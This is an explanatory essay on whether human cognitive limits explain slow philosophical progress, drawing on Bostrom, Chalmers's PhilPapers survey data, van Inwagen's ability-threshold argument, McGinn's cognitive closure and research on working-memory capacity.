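# Do human cognitive limits explain slow philosophical progress, and would a more capable species settle disputes such as Sleeping Beauty?

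## What is the claim about human limits, and what is it meant to explain?

Philosophy makes progress when philosophers move toward answers to their own questions, and they disagree about how much progress there has been, if any. They still argue about whether the mind is physical, whether people have free will and what makes an act wrong, and they have nothing like the agreement that chemists have about the elements. Their disputes range from the oldest problems in philosophy to small modern ones, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, a short puzzle about probability that has divided specialists for about 25 years.

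One possible explanation for slow philosophical progress is that the arguments are too hard for human beings, as algebra is too hard for apes. Perhaps much more capable beings would have settled most of our disputes long ago.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that progress on the "eternal problems" may be slow and wobbly because of the "unsuitability of the human cortex for philosophical work" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). If so, our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", only just able to do philosophy at all. Nobody would expect a dog that manages a few upright steps to walk far that way. Similarly, people may be able to pose a philosophical question and follow an argument about it but still be far from able to answer it.

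### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the limits claim runs as follows:

1. Philosophers have converged little on their central questions. (Convergence is growth over time in the share of a community that accepts the same answer.)
2. The arguments about those questions exceed what human minds can assess.
3. Where they do, psychological and social causes, such as temperament and training, fix people's opinions.
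4. A sufficiently more capable species would therefore settle many of the disputes. (A more capable species means beings, evolved, engineered or artificial, whose general reasoning exceeds ours about as far as ours exceeds that of apes.)

A critic can reject any of the steps. Some philosophers reject step 1 and hold that most of their predecessors' problems have been solved. Someone who accepts step 1 can still blame the questions rather than a lack of intelligence. There may be no moral facts to agree on, for example, or the two sides in the free will debate may mean different things by "free". Step 3 needs separate support, because people who cannot assess an argument could in principle withhold judgement. The "therefore" in step 4 assumes that the questions have answers and that lack of ability is the main thing keeping us from them. A very clever species might clear up all our confusions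 and still find that the remaining disputes were matters of taste.

The word "settle" also needs care, because agreement, truth and knowledge are different things. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a person may know something that every colleague denies. He thinks he would still know that he is conscious even if any number of his peers rejected the existence of consciousness. But a community does not collectively know an answer if its experts seriously disagree about it, even if some members do know it. A community can also agree on a false answer because its members share a blind spot or a teacher. Step 1 is about agreement, which anyone can count, but Step 4 has to be about more than that. If the members of a more capable species all gave the same answer to the mind–body problem because they had inherited the same temperament,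 their agreement would not settle it.

Ability, too, can differ between individuals or between species. Chalmers remarks that the most able philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest do. This seems to count against the limits claim, since if lack of ability were the problem, one might expect the most able philosophers to be converging. A defender can reply that even they are not very able. Bostrom holds, in another of the passages on Goodreads, that on a less parochial view a dumb and a clever person "have nearly indistinguishable minds". The reply has some force, but that small range includes both people who can prove theorems and people who can't, so small differences in ability sometimes matter a great deal.

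By writing results down, dividing the work and building instruments, people can answer questions over a few centuries that none of them could answer alone. The relevant notion is therefore the *ability threshold* for a class of questions, which is the lowest level of intellectual ability at which a species could answer them. Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician, argues that human beings are probably below the threshold for philosophy, while Chalmers regards the matter as open.

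### Measuring convergence

Almost everyone in this debate grants that philosophy has made some progress. Chalmers's thesis is that philosophers as a community have not converged to a large degree on true answers to the big questions. The big questions of a period are the ones its philosophers would list as such, and Chalmers expects their lists to overlap heavily (mind and body, knowledge of the external world, the principles of morality, God, free will). Convergence over a period is the rise in agreement between its start and its end. Chalmers counts it as large if it matches the convergence on the big questions of the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology) over the same years.

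To measure the degree of agreement, Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between pairs of respondents and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. In a simplified case, a question has two answers and "chance" means that everyone tosses a coin, so half of all pairs would disagree by chance. A community that splits 60 to 40 then scores 0.04, one that splits 80 to 20 scores 0.36, and one that splits 99 to 1 scores 0.96. A high score therefore requires near-unanimity, which suits the purpose because the sciences often reach it.

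The argument for the thesis has two premises. The first, which is empirical, is that philosophers have converged far less on their big questions than scientists have on theirs. The second is that if there has been no large convergence, there has been no large convergence to the *truth*. The second premise could fail, though it sounds trivial, if scientists had been converging strongly on falsehoods while philosophers edged toward the right answers, but few people would want to defend philosophy that way.

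The choice of benchmark matters more. Chalmers leaves the social and cognitive sciences out of the comparison because their practitioners have arguably converged less. Next to economics, philosophy might not look so odd, and people don't usually attribute economists' disagreements to human cognitive limits. Chalmers suspects that the social sciences converge less for a separate reason, the messiness of social systems. So the claim about limits is supposed to explain why philosophy has converged less than the most successful inquiries people have ever conducted.

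### What philosophers answered in 2009 and 2020

The polling record begins in 2009, when Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget ran the first PhilPapers Survey. Ideally there would also be polls of philosophers from 1809 and 1909. The survey put thirty multiple-choice questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of them in the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking philosophy. About 47% replied. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or decline the options in various ways.

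Only one view drew more than 80%: realism about the external world, the position that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. Three others passed 70% (atheism, scientific realism, and the existence of knowledge that does not rest on experience) and three more passed 60%. On the remaining 23 questions the leading view had less than 60%. The figures for the questions that Chalmers counts among the traditional big ones, with "accept" and "lean toward" added together, were these:

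| Question | Leading answer | Next answer |
|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-skeptical realism, 82% | Skepticism, 5% |
| God | Atheism, 73% | Theism, 15% |
| Free will | Compatibilism (free will can coexist with determinism), 59% | Libertarianism (free will exists and cannot), 14% |
| Mind | Physicalism, 57% | Non-physicalism, 27% |
| Status of morality | Moral realism, 56% | Moral anti-realism, 28% |
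| Nature of philosophy | Naturalism, 50% | Non-naturalism, 26% |
| Source of knowledge | Empiricism, 35% | Rationalism, 28% |
| What makes acts right | Deontology (duties and constraints), 26% | Consequentialism (outcomes), 24% |

Excluding everyone who chose neither option, the coin-toss version of alpha is about 0.43 for the answers about God and about 0.13 for those about the mind. It would be close to 1 for physicists asked whether matter consists of atoms.

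Eleven years later, Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, including the original thirty. In this wider group, even realism about the external world fell just below 80%, with atheism at 67% and physicalism at 52%. The 2020 group included many more departments and a higher proportion of theists, and the pollsters had also changed how they counted people who skipped a question, so these numbers do not show that philosophers have retreated from these views since 2009.

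To measure real change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 respondents from similar departments in 2020. They computed a "swing" for each view, the change in its support relative to the average support for all the answers to that question. (On a question with two answers, a swing of 4 points means the gap between them moved by 8.) The biggest swing, 7.5 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standards for counting as "knowing" something stay the same in every conversation. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points, and classical logic lost as much. On the other 28 questions, no view moved by more than 4.4 points.

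The directions of these changes are more informative than their sizes. Some changes enlarged an existing majority, such as the one for compatibilism about free will, which gained 3.5 points. Others favored the minority. The Humean view that laws of nature are only regularities in what happens gained 4.3 points, which left philosophers more evenly divided about laws. On two questions, whether aesthetic value is objective and whether moral judgements motivate by themselves, the leading answer fell behind its rival. Opinion drifted in those years, and any pull toward consensus was too weak to stand out.

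Eleven years is a short time, and a survey of chemists over the same years might also have found little change, because they already agreed. Bourget and Chalmers also followed the people in the 2009 target group who answered in 2020, and most net changes among them were under 2 points. They take this to fit the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. It does fit, but the net changes would also be small if many people had switched sides in both directions.

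The one near-consensus, realism about the external world, is more limited than it looks, because philosophers who agree that the skeptic is wrong disagree about why. Chalmers notes that the traditional puzzle was less whether there is an external world than how we could know about it. The 2020 questionnaire had an item on the strongest reply to the skeptic, and no reply attracted even a quarter of those who answered.

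Eric Dietrich, in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, finds the same pattern in ethics. He says that every philosopher now holds that slavery is wrong, but that activists and politicians brought about this change and philosophers accepted it later. He adds that no two philosophers would give the same explanation of why slavery is wrong. Dietrich takes the extreme position that philosophy has made no progress since antiquity. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in the physics lecture but raises his hand to correct the professor in the metaphysics class. Few philosophers go as far as Dietrich. When philosophers were asked in 2020 whether there is any philosophical progress, 4% said none, 47% said a little and 42% said a lot.

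### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Lists of old problems can be used to measure progress over the past century, a period that opinion polls don't cover. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for his successors to work on. By Chalmers's count in 2015, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Chalmers compares these with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), such as whether matter exists, what justifies induction, and whether there are universals. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's questions, and they have come close on almost none.

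Mathematics has since gained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and the most famous part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that he had worked with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted it.

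The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No human could take in the whole argument, yet experts certified its conclusion within a day, because a computer can check a formal proof without any insight. This bears on step 2 of the limits claim, since it shows that an argument's size does not by itself prevent agreement if everyone accepts the starting points and the rules. Philosophers rarely have that kind of agreement, because an informed opponent can usually reject one of their premises without giving up much else.

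The comparison between Hilbert's and Russell's lists is suggestive but a bit unfair. Hilbert chose research problems, most of them sharply stated, that he thought mathematicians might be able to solve. Russell was writing an introduction for general readers and chose questions that had already lasted for centuries, so his list favored questions that are hard to settle. A fairer comparison might use the technical problems that specialists in logic or the theory of meaning were working on in 1912, and philosophy's record on those would surely look better. Still, selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between ten clear solutions to Hilbert's problems and none to Russell's.

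### The optimists' case

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar argues that pessimists judge progress by the wrong unit. An example is philosophy's most famous problem, the relation of mind to body, as René Descartes posed it in the seventeenth century. Descartes held that matter is extension in space. He thought that geometry gives us a perfectly clear idea of extension, that we have an equally clear idea of thought, and that comparing the two shows that thought is something else, so materialism is false. But later scientists and philosophers came to believe that matter is whatever fills space, and what that is remains an open question. Nobody therefore has the complete and clear idea of matter that Descartes's argument requires, so the argument fails. Stoljar concludes that Descartes's problem has been solved.

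Stoljar treats David Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume asked how it could be rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume's skeptical answer depends on deductivism, the assumption that an inference is rational only if the premises logically guarantee the conclusion. Almost all contemporary philosophers reject deductivism because premises can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

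Both cases are what Stoljar calls boundary problems, which consist of three theses that cannot all be true. The first is that there is a certain limit on what can be true or reasonable (for example, every truth is a function of truths about extension). The second is that some item, if it existed, would fall outside that limit (as truths about consciousness would). The third is that the item exists. Philosophers have tended to solve these problems by discovering that the limit was wrong.

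Stoljar answers the obvious objection, that people are still arguing about mind and body, by saying that the questions have changed although the topic has lasted, just as historians still study the fall of Rome without asking what their predecessors asked. In a piece for OUPblog, he adds examples from within living memory. Around 1960, W. V. O. Quine asked how words can have meanings if behaviour must determine meaning but does not. Philosophers dealt with the question by giving up the behaviourist assumption that behaviour must determine meaning. In the same period, philosophers of history asked how there could be causes in history if causes require strict laws and history has none. Better accounts of causation, by Donald Davidson and others, weakened the link between causes and strict laws.

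Stoljar is right that a new question on an old topic is no sign of failure, since physicists keep finding new questions too. But each of these solutions leaves an old question open. Rejecting the idea that matter is extension defeats Descartes's argument for dualism, but it doesn't settle whether dualism or materialism is true, and in 2009 respondents preferred physicalism by only about two to one. The solution to Hume's problem is itself doubtful, because Hume also argued that anyone who defends induction by its past success is already relying on induction, and giving up deductivism does not answer that argument.

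Stoljar rejects the complaint that progress of this kind is merely negative. He argues that a conflict among three theses can be resolved only by dropping one, so any solution must be partly negative. That seems correct about paradoxes, but, as Stoljar grants, people who ask what the mind *is* want more than the removal of a paradox. He maintains that philosophers have made progress on that question too, and cites the now widespread idea that conscious states consist in awareness of properties.

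Much of this is compatible with Chalmers's thesis, as he acknowledges. He accepts that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, most of them negative or conditional, and guesses that 10 to 20% more philosophers may have held true beliefs in 2009 about the big questions of 1809 than did at the time. His standard example of a small success, which van Inwagen also uses, is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published the counterexamples in 1963, and textbooks treat them as decisive. Yet in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned toward "justified true belief". Some may have had a modified version in mind, but the best example of philosophical consensus is still less secure than philosophers tend to assume.

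The most popular explanation among philosophers is that whenever people find a method that conclusively answers some group of philosophical questions, the method becomes a new discipline and the questions stop counting as philosophy. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated from it later. On this account, the questions left in philosophy are always the ones without agreed answers, so it is unsurprising that surveys of philosophers find little agreement.

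This account has considerable merit, and it weakens the inference from slow philosophical progress to feeble human minds, because some of the credit for physics belongs to the same minds working on what was once the same subject. Chalmers finds two gaps in it. First, the sciences that left philosophy often didn't resolve its biggest questions. Psychologists have not settled how mind relates to body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Second, the account explains why unresolved questions keep the label "philosophy", but not why these particular questions are unresolved. Unless it is sheer luck that people found a method for studying falling bodies and none for free will, something about the question of free will, or about how well it suits human minds, must explain the difference.

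## Why think the hard questions of philosophy lie above human ability?

Van Inwagen argues for a limit on human philosophy by comparing us with imaginary species of lower and higher intelligence. In *Metaphysics* (2009), an introduction to the study of ultimate reality, he asks readers to suppose, "unrealistically", that IQ tests measure intellectual ability and, "even more unrealistically", that they measure the abilities that bring success in metaphysics. (The average human score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) He argues that a species with a mean IQ of 60 pretty clearly could not solve the problems of metaphysics, and that one with a mean of 160 would be better placed than we are. He then asks why the minimum mean IQ needed to solve them should be 90 or 95, just low enough for us to meet it, when it could be 130, 170 or 250.

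Van Inwagen concludes only that if people can't find out why there is anything at all, or how thought and feeling are possible, their failure is not a further mystery, because they never had any reason to think they were capable of it. Someone could accept that and still think people have a decent chance of succeeding.

Chalmers reports a way to strengthen the argument. We are probably not far above the threshold, because if we were, philosophers would have made more progress by now. We are also unlikely to be only just at it, so it probably lies above us.

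Christopher Daly, writing in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, treats persistent disagreement as evidence against philosophical progress as long as nobody has a suitable alternative explanation for it. For instance, if the successful parts of philosophy keep becoming sciences, then judging people by the questions that remain underestimates what they can do. But the record may really be as poor as van Inwagen thinks.

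### The argument with numbers

As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks the mean IQ a species needs to answer philosophy's hard questions is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 250. The observer then learns how little progress philosophers have made and rules out 60 to 90, because humans would have done better if the threshold were that low. Of the remaining 160 points, 150 lie above the human mean of 100, so the chance that the questions are too hard for us is 150/160, or about 94%.

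Most of that 94% was there before the observer learned anything about philosophy. The observer's estimate started at 150/190, or 79%, because most of the range lies above 100.

Chalmers doubts that a threshold near our own level is so improbable. He thinks people are only just able enough to handle a vast range of questions in mathematics and science well. There may be a level of ability at which a very wide range of questions can be answered over time, and humans may be at it. This would not be much of a coincidence. Biological evolution is slow compared with human history, so a species that becomes able to build up knowledge will probably start doing so while it is still barely able to. Chalmers does not find it obvious whether philosophical questions fall within that range.

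To see how much this matters, put half of the initial probability on the band from 90 to 100, and spread the other half evenly from 60 to 250 as before. Once the observer has ruled out 60 to 90, the part above 100 has a weight of 0.5 × 150/190, or about 0.395, out of a remaining total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 160/190, or about 0.921. The chance that the threshold lies above us falls to about 43%. Shortening the range also makes a difference, as the middle row of this table shows:

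| Starting assumption about the threshold | Chance that it is above 100, before looking at philosophy's record | Chance after ruling out 60 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 60 to 250 | 79% | 94% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 60 to 130 | 43% | 75% |
| Half the probability on 90 to 100, the rest even from 60 to 250 | 39% | 43% |

So the argument depends on the observer's prior (what the observer believed before looking at the evidence). Van Inwagen's only reason for preferring the top row to the bottom one is that he can't see why the cut-off should be near us, and Chalmers has suggested why it might be.

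The record may be stronger evidence than this simple exclusion allows. If philosophy had the same threshold as mathematics, we would expect philosophers to have done about as well as mathematicians, and they haven't. Suppose that progress as slow as ours is only half as likely with a threshold between 90 and 100 as with a higher one. The 43% then rises to 60%, and the 94% to 97%. An observer who starts from Chalmers's suggestion would lean toward van Inwagen's conclusion, but only slightly.

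### One scale, one threshold?

The calculation relies on a scale that van Inwagen himself calls unrealistic. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, not how much ability they have, so nobody can say whether the step from 90 to 100 is as large as the step from 240 to 250. It is therefore arbitrary to assume that the threshold is equally likely to fall at any IQ point. On a scale that measured ability by the range of questions it opens up, the ten IQ points just below our level might count for as much as everything from 100 to 250. If the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale from an IQ of 90 upward, the calculation would give 50%.

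A species' mean IQ is also a poor guide to what it can discover, because discoveries depend heavily on its ablest members. If IQs varied in the duller species as they do in ours, about one in 260 of its members would score above 100. About one human in 30,000 should score above 160, or roughly a quarter of a million people alive today. The cleverer species would have billions of members that able, and a few far abler than any human, but some people alive today would already be average members of it.

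Philosophical ability may also be different from general ability. Soyo_Kim's *Van Inwagen (2008). Metaphysics (1) Introduction* (2025) excerpts an earlier part of the book, in which van Inwagen argues that stupidity alone can't explain why philosophers lack established results. Descartes invented analytic geometry and Leibniz invented the infinitesimal calculus, yet their philosophical work was as controversial as anyone else's. This could mean that philosophy requires more of the same ability than inventing the calculus does, or equally that the two require different abilities.

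Colin McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, favors the explanation that philosophy requires different abilities from ours. He compares our failure in philosophy to our inability to fly unaided, which has nothing to do with ranking too low on a general scale of animal ability. He imagines beings with our talents reversed, who succeeded early in philosophy but lag badly in physics, and it would be hard to say whether they or we were more capable.

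In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai describes a mind that might count as highly intelligent but could not do philosophy at all. It is an idealized computer program that starts with a fixed probability for every hypothesis it can represent, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the best expected result. It could never realize that its starting probabilities were wrong, or that its rule for revising them was wrong for some situations. People can at least question their own reasoning in these ways.

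General ability is still relevant. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and humans are better than apes at both mathematics and philosophy. But a species could be far better than us at most kinds of reasoning and still lack the abilities philosophy requires. The limits claim is safer if "more capable" includes those abilities, but it is also less informative, since nobody knows what they are.

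Philosophical questions may also have different thresholds. Gettier needed only a couple of counterexamples to undermine a definition of knowledge, whereas the relation between consciousness and the brain seems much harder to work out. If 100 open questions had thresholds spaced evenly from 90 to 250, about six would fall between 90 and 100, and people could hope to answer those without becoming cleverer. So even on the assumption that suits van Inwagen best, his argument supports pessimism about most open questions and some hope for a few.

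### What evolution favored

Evolutionary history might give us a reason to expect human abilities to fall short of the level needed to answer hard philosophical questions. Being right about universals did not help our ancestors have more children. If natural selection never favored philosophical ability, there is no particular reason to expect ours to be sufficient for these questions.

McGinn develops this argument by proposing that the biological function of human reasoning is to make us flexible. A fly at a window keeps hitting the glass because it acts on instinct, while a person can change a belief when circumstances change, and then act differently. But a creature that is good at revising its beliefs may still be unable to form the right ones about a deep subject, because it could be limited to a very narrow range of ideas.

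The standard reply is that abilities that evolved for one purpose can serve others. *Homo sapiens* did not evolve to do physics or make surrealist art, but people do both. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* suggests that people needed logical reasoning to make lunar calendars and plan for food cycles, and abstraction to make stone tools and shelters. They later applied the same abilities to things like calculus that had no direct bearing on survival. If science can develop this way, perhaps philosophy can too.

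McGinn thinks people should be far more surprised by such by-products than they are. He adds that a by-product is likely to inherit the limits of the ability it came from. If a creature's reasoning had evolved only to help it get around underground tunnels, we would want to know how it could extend to understanding the lives of birds. McGinn thinks we can sketch such an explanation for physics, because physicists refined people's everyday awareness of matter in space. He sees no similar route from everyday thinking to a theory of consciousness or free will, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one.

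This demand is fair, but it makes the evolutionary argument depend mostly on McGinn's judgement that everyday thinking does not lead to the answers. He bases that judgement largely on the failure of philosophers so far, so the argument is less independent of that failure than it looks.

Another version of the argument concerns how people chose their leaders and mates. Human intelligence seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required, as *The evolution of language by sexual selection* points out, so survival alone may not explain it. Ward Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, suggests that our ancestors increasingly judged one another by whether their beliefs were true, which they could do reliably only for beliefs they could check. Selection therefore improved people's thinking about checkable matters. An ancestor who reached a correct conclusion in metaphysics could not show that it was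 correct, so it did not impress anyone. Reaching it also took energy, and the brain already uses about 20% of the body's calories.

Blondé admits that this is a "just-so story", a plausible evolutionary explanation that nobody has properly tested. He supports it with cases in which people who share a scientific outlook still disagree about metaphysical problems he considers simple. One is Sleeping Beauty, where he thinks the answer 1/3 follows from logic alone and people who answer 1/2 are resisting that logic. They would deny this, so the example is good evidence of a philosophical weakness only for someone who already agrees with Blondé about the puzzle.

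Chalmers raises the more general difficulty of explaining why the same argument does not apply to abstract mathematics and highly theoretical science. Our ancestors had no more use for the Riemann hypothesis than for a theory of universals. If a lack of selection for an ability were enough to make people fail, they should have failed at this kind of mathematics and science.

Wei Dai thinks people have made more progress in philosophy than evolution would lead us to expect. They began with no concept of probability, worked out how to value gambles, then developed rules for revising beliefs and making decisions, and later found reasons to think those rules were wrong or incomplete. Wei Dai considers three explanations without choosing among them: nearly all possible minds can do philosophy, our ability arose as a side effect of something else, or we were just lucky.

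A defender of the evolutionary argument can reply that people get much more help in mathematics and science than in philosophy. Mathematics students practice on thousands of exercises with known answers. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and scientists can test even an attractive theory by experiment. According to Chalmers, scientists often reject both a theory that conflicts with the evidence and the revised versions its supporters could offer. Philosophers can nearly always find a revised version that their critics cannot rule out, so their arguments tend to lead to more sophisticated disagreement.

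Checking can make up for a good deal of weakness in reasoning. If a person has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 20-step argument right, independently of the other steps, the chance of getting the whole argument right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. A method that catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.5% per step and raise the chance of getting the whole argument right to about 90%. Without that method, a thinker would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to do equally well.

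On this account, evolution may have favored neither mathematical nor philosophical ability, and people have made more progress in mathematics because they can find out when they are wrong. Wei Dai's example fits, since probability is an area of philosophy in which people can prove theorems. But the account weakens the case for blaming slow progress on limited ability, because the ability needed to answer a question would depend on the methods available. A species no smarter than ours might answer questions that would otherwise require much abler thinkers if it found a good way to check philosophical arguments.

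## What kind of limit could keep people from the answers?

Whether a better way of checking arguments would help philosophers depends on why they fail to answer hard questions. They might lack a concept that the answer requires, as a dog lacks the concept of a prime number. They might have the concepts but be unable to hold the whole argument in mind. Or they might follow the argument but misjudge it because they want one side to win or studied under someone who took that side. These problems have different remedies, which is a reason not to attribute them all to limited intelligence. A notebook helps someone who loses track of an argument, but it can't supply a concept that nobody has or make anyone impartial.

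### Concepts people might lack

McGinn's hypothesis in *Problems in Philosophy* is that people lack the necessary concepts. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property (quoted in Vlerick and Boudry 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). Another kind of mind might still grasp the same property. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, McGinn calls a question a "problem" for creatures that could in principle answer it and a "mystery" for creatures that could not. A mystery need not involve anything supernatural, since even steam engines would still be natural objects if nobody were able to understand them.

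McGinn illustrates this with imaginary beings who cannot conceive of gaps inside an object. They understand the space between two rocks, but they think of each rock as continuous. Eventually they ask how an object can shrink under pressure or break. Suppose the answer is that objects consist of small particles with empty space between them. We would find this elementary, but they could never think of it. McGinn expects that they would treat the question as a deep philosophical problem, and some might start to doubt that material objects exist.

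McGinn conjectures that people make sense of things in only one way, which he calls "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. They start with simple elements and look for the rules by which these combine and change. Physicists do this with particles, linguists with words and geometers with lines and planes. The method seems to fail for consciousness, because nobody can see how any arrangement of brain cells adds up to the experience of seeing red. He suspects that consciousness has a natural explanation that doesn't take the form of elements and rules.

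McGinn takes our bewilderment as a sign of a cognitive limit. Small children learn without lessons to talk about what people see, want and decide, yet adults are baffled when they ask how seeing or deciding fits into the physical world. McGinn thinks that one part of the mind supplies everyday psychology and a different part reflects on it, so people may be unable to explain concepts they easily use. Philosophers then move among four positions. They reduce the puzzling thing to something familiar, declare it basic and inexplicable, appeal to the supernatural, or deny that it exists. He suggests that they never settle on one because they can't form the true answer.

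Strict closure covers less of philosophy than the limits claim. McGinn applies it mainly to questions about the mind, including free will and knowledge. He classes ethical disputes separately, as "issues" that no scientific theory could answer. Strict closure also implies that people will have no success on the questions it covers, whereas the limits claim is about slow progress.

A weaker version of McGinn's hypothesis fits slow progress better. Our minds may be badly suited to philosophy, so people have to use abilities meant for something else, just as an adult might work out with effort a language whose grammar no child could pick up naturally. McGinn leans toward full closure, but he asks readers only to take the hypothesis seriously.

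### The biological premise

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to expect cognitive closure somewhere. In a passage quoted in Walker's *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, he argues that a creature's built-in structure constrains which concepts it can acquire, so there will be thoughts it cannot think. We readily accept this about every other species. Fodor remarks that nobody would be impressed by an armchair proof that the true science must be accessible to spiders. Chomsky makes a similar point about our "science-forming faculty", the abilities people use in scientific inquiry. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Chomsky thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology should find it a truism that human understanding has limits.

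The premise is hard to deny, but it implies only that some thoughts are out of reach and gives no reason to think that the true theory of consciousness or free will is among them. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, complains that people often infer that we are closed to particular aspects of the world from the fact that biology constrains science.

The comparison with other animals may also mislead. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may resemble adding machines, while humans are more like a general-purpose computer, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time. The example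 is a good reason to avoid confident pessimism. But a general-purpose computer still needs the right program, and people might never find the one that philosophy requires.

### Does bewilderment mean that the answer is out of reach?

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of conflating two ways of failing to understand. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce the true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to the theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even if they were given it. McGinn wants to establish representational closure, but he mostly describes people feeling confused and finding every available theory bizarre.

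Mathematicians can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can picture one. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions while admitting that it is counterintuitive. Conversely, people once found Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy easy to grasp, though it was false.

McGinn himself strengthens this objection when he says in a note that quantum physics is puzzling, at least in some respects, because it resists a CALM interpretation. If so, physicists have already found a very successful theory that doesn't fit the CALM pattern, and people might also be able to find a theory of consciousness that doesn't fit it.

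A question can also bewilder people because it rests on a mistake. Vlerick and Boudry point out that nobody should expect a natural explanation of how an eternal soul enters and leaves the body, since no such thing happens. Asking how the brain gives rise to experience could involve a similar mistake.

Closure doesn't always produce bewilderment either, so we may be closed to a great deal that has never puzzled anyone. Morton (2014), in *Lockhart's problem*, describes a week-old orphan puppy that drinks cow's milk from a vet's bottle. It isn't puzzled, because it can't tell a bottle from a teat. Physicists might similarly settle on a false explanation of dark matter and remain content with it, because they couldn't draw the distinctions that would expose the error. McGinn's imaginary beings are a special case, because they have enough concepts to ask their question but too few to answer it.

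Vlerick and Boudry grant that refuting McGinn's argument does not show that our minds are open to everything. Their best example is quantum mechanics, which physicists can accept without grasping it because its predictions come true. The example transfers badly to philosophy, because philosophers seldom have a test like that and judge an answer largely by whether it makes sense to them. They would probably reject the true theory of free will if it struck everyone as nonsense.

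### Too much to hold in mind

Even people with all the right concepts may be unable to consider enough of them at once. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many interacting variables a person can handle. This is difficult to measure because people cut a large problem into smaller ones or treat several items as one. In an example from the press summary *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a baker thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg together as a single step. The psychologists therefore used statistical interactions, which nobody can interpret correctly by looking at only some of the variables.

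Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. That is a two-way interaction. It becomes a three-way interaction if the gap between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, and a four-way interaction if that difference in turn depends on how rich the cakes are. Each variable had two values, so a graph of a three-way interaction needed 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 bars and a graph of a four-way interaction needed 16.

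Thirty academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data completed sentences describing the bars. The psychologists also compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that together had about as much text and as many bars, to rule out the possibility that people did worse on complex problems simply because there was more to read.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. A typical comment was "I just lost track." Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

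Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it, can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a model with room for four units to one with room for seven. Either capacity is small, and small differences in capacity could matter a lot. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at once, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Adults also know far more than five-year-olds, so the ability to relate one more thing can't explain everything that adults can do and five-year-olds can't. Still, a species that could relate eight or ten things at once might find some of our hardest arguments easy to take in.

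People cope by combining several variables into one, but this hides how the variables are related. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads velocity off a dial has one quantity to think about instead of three, but the dial doesn't show how velocity depends on distance and time. Philosophers do something similar with words like "evidence" and "rational", and they may lose sight of a relation that the argument depends on.

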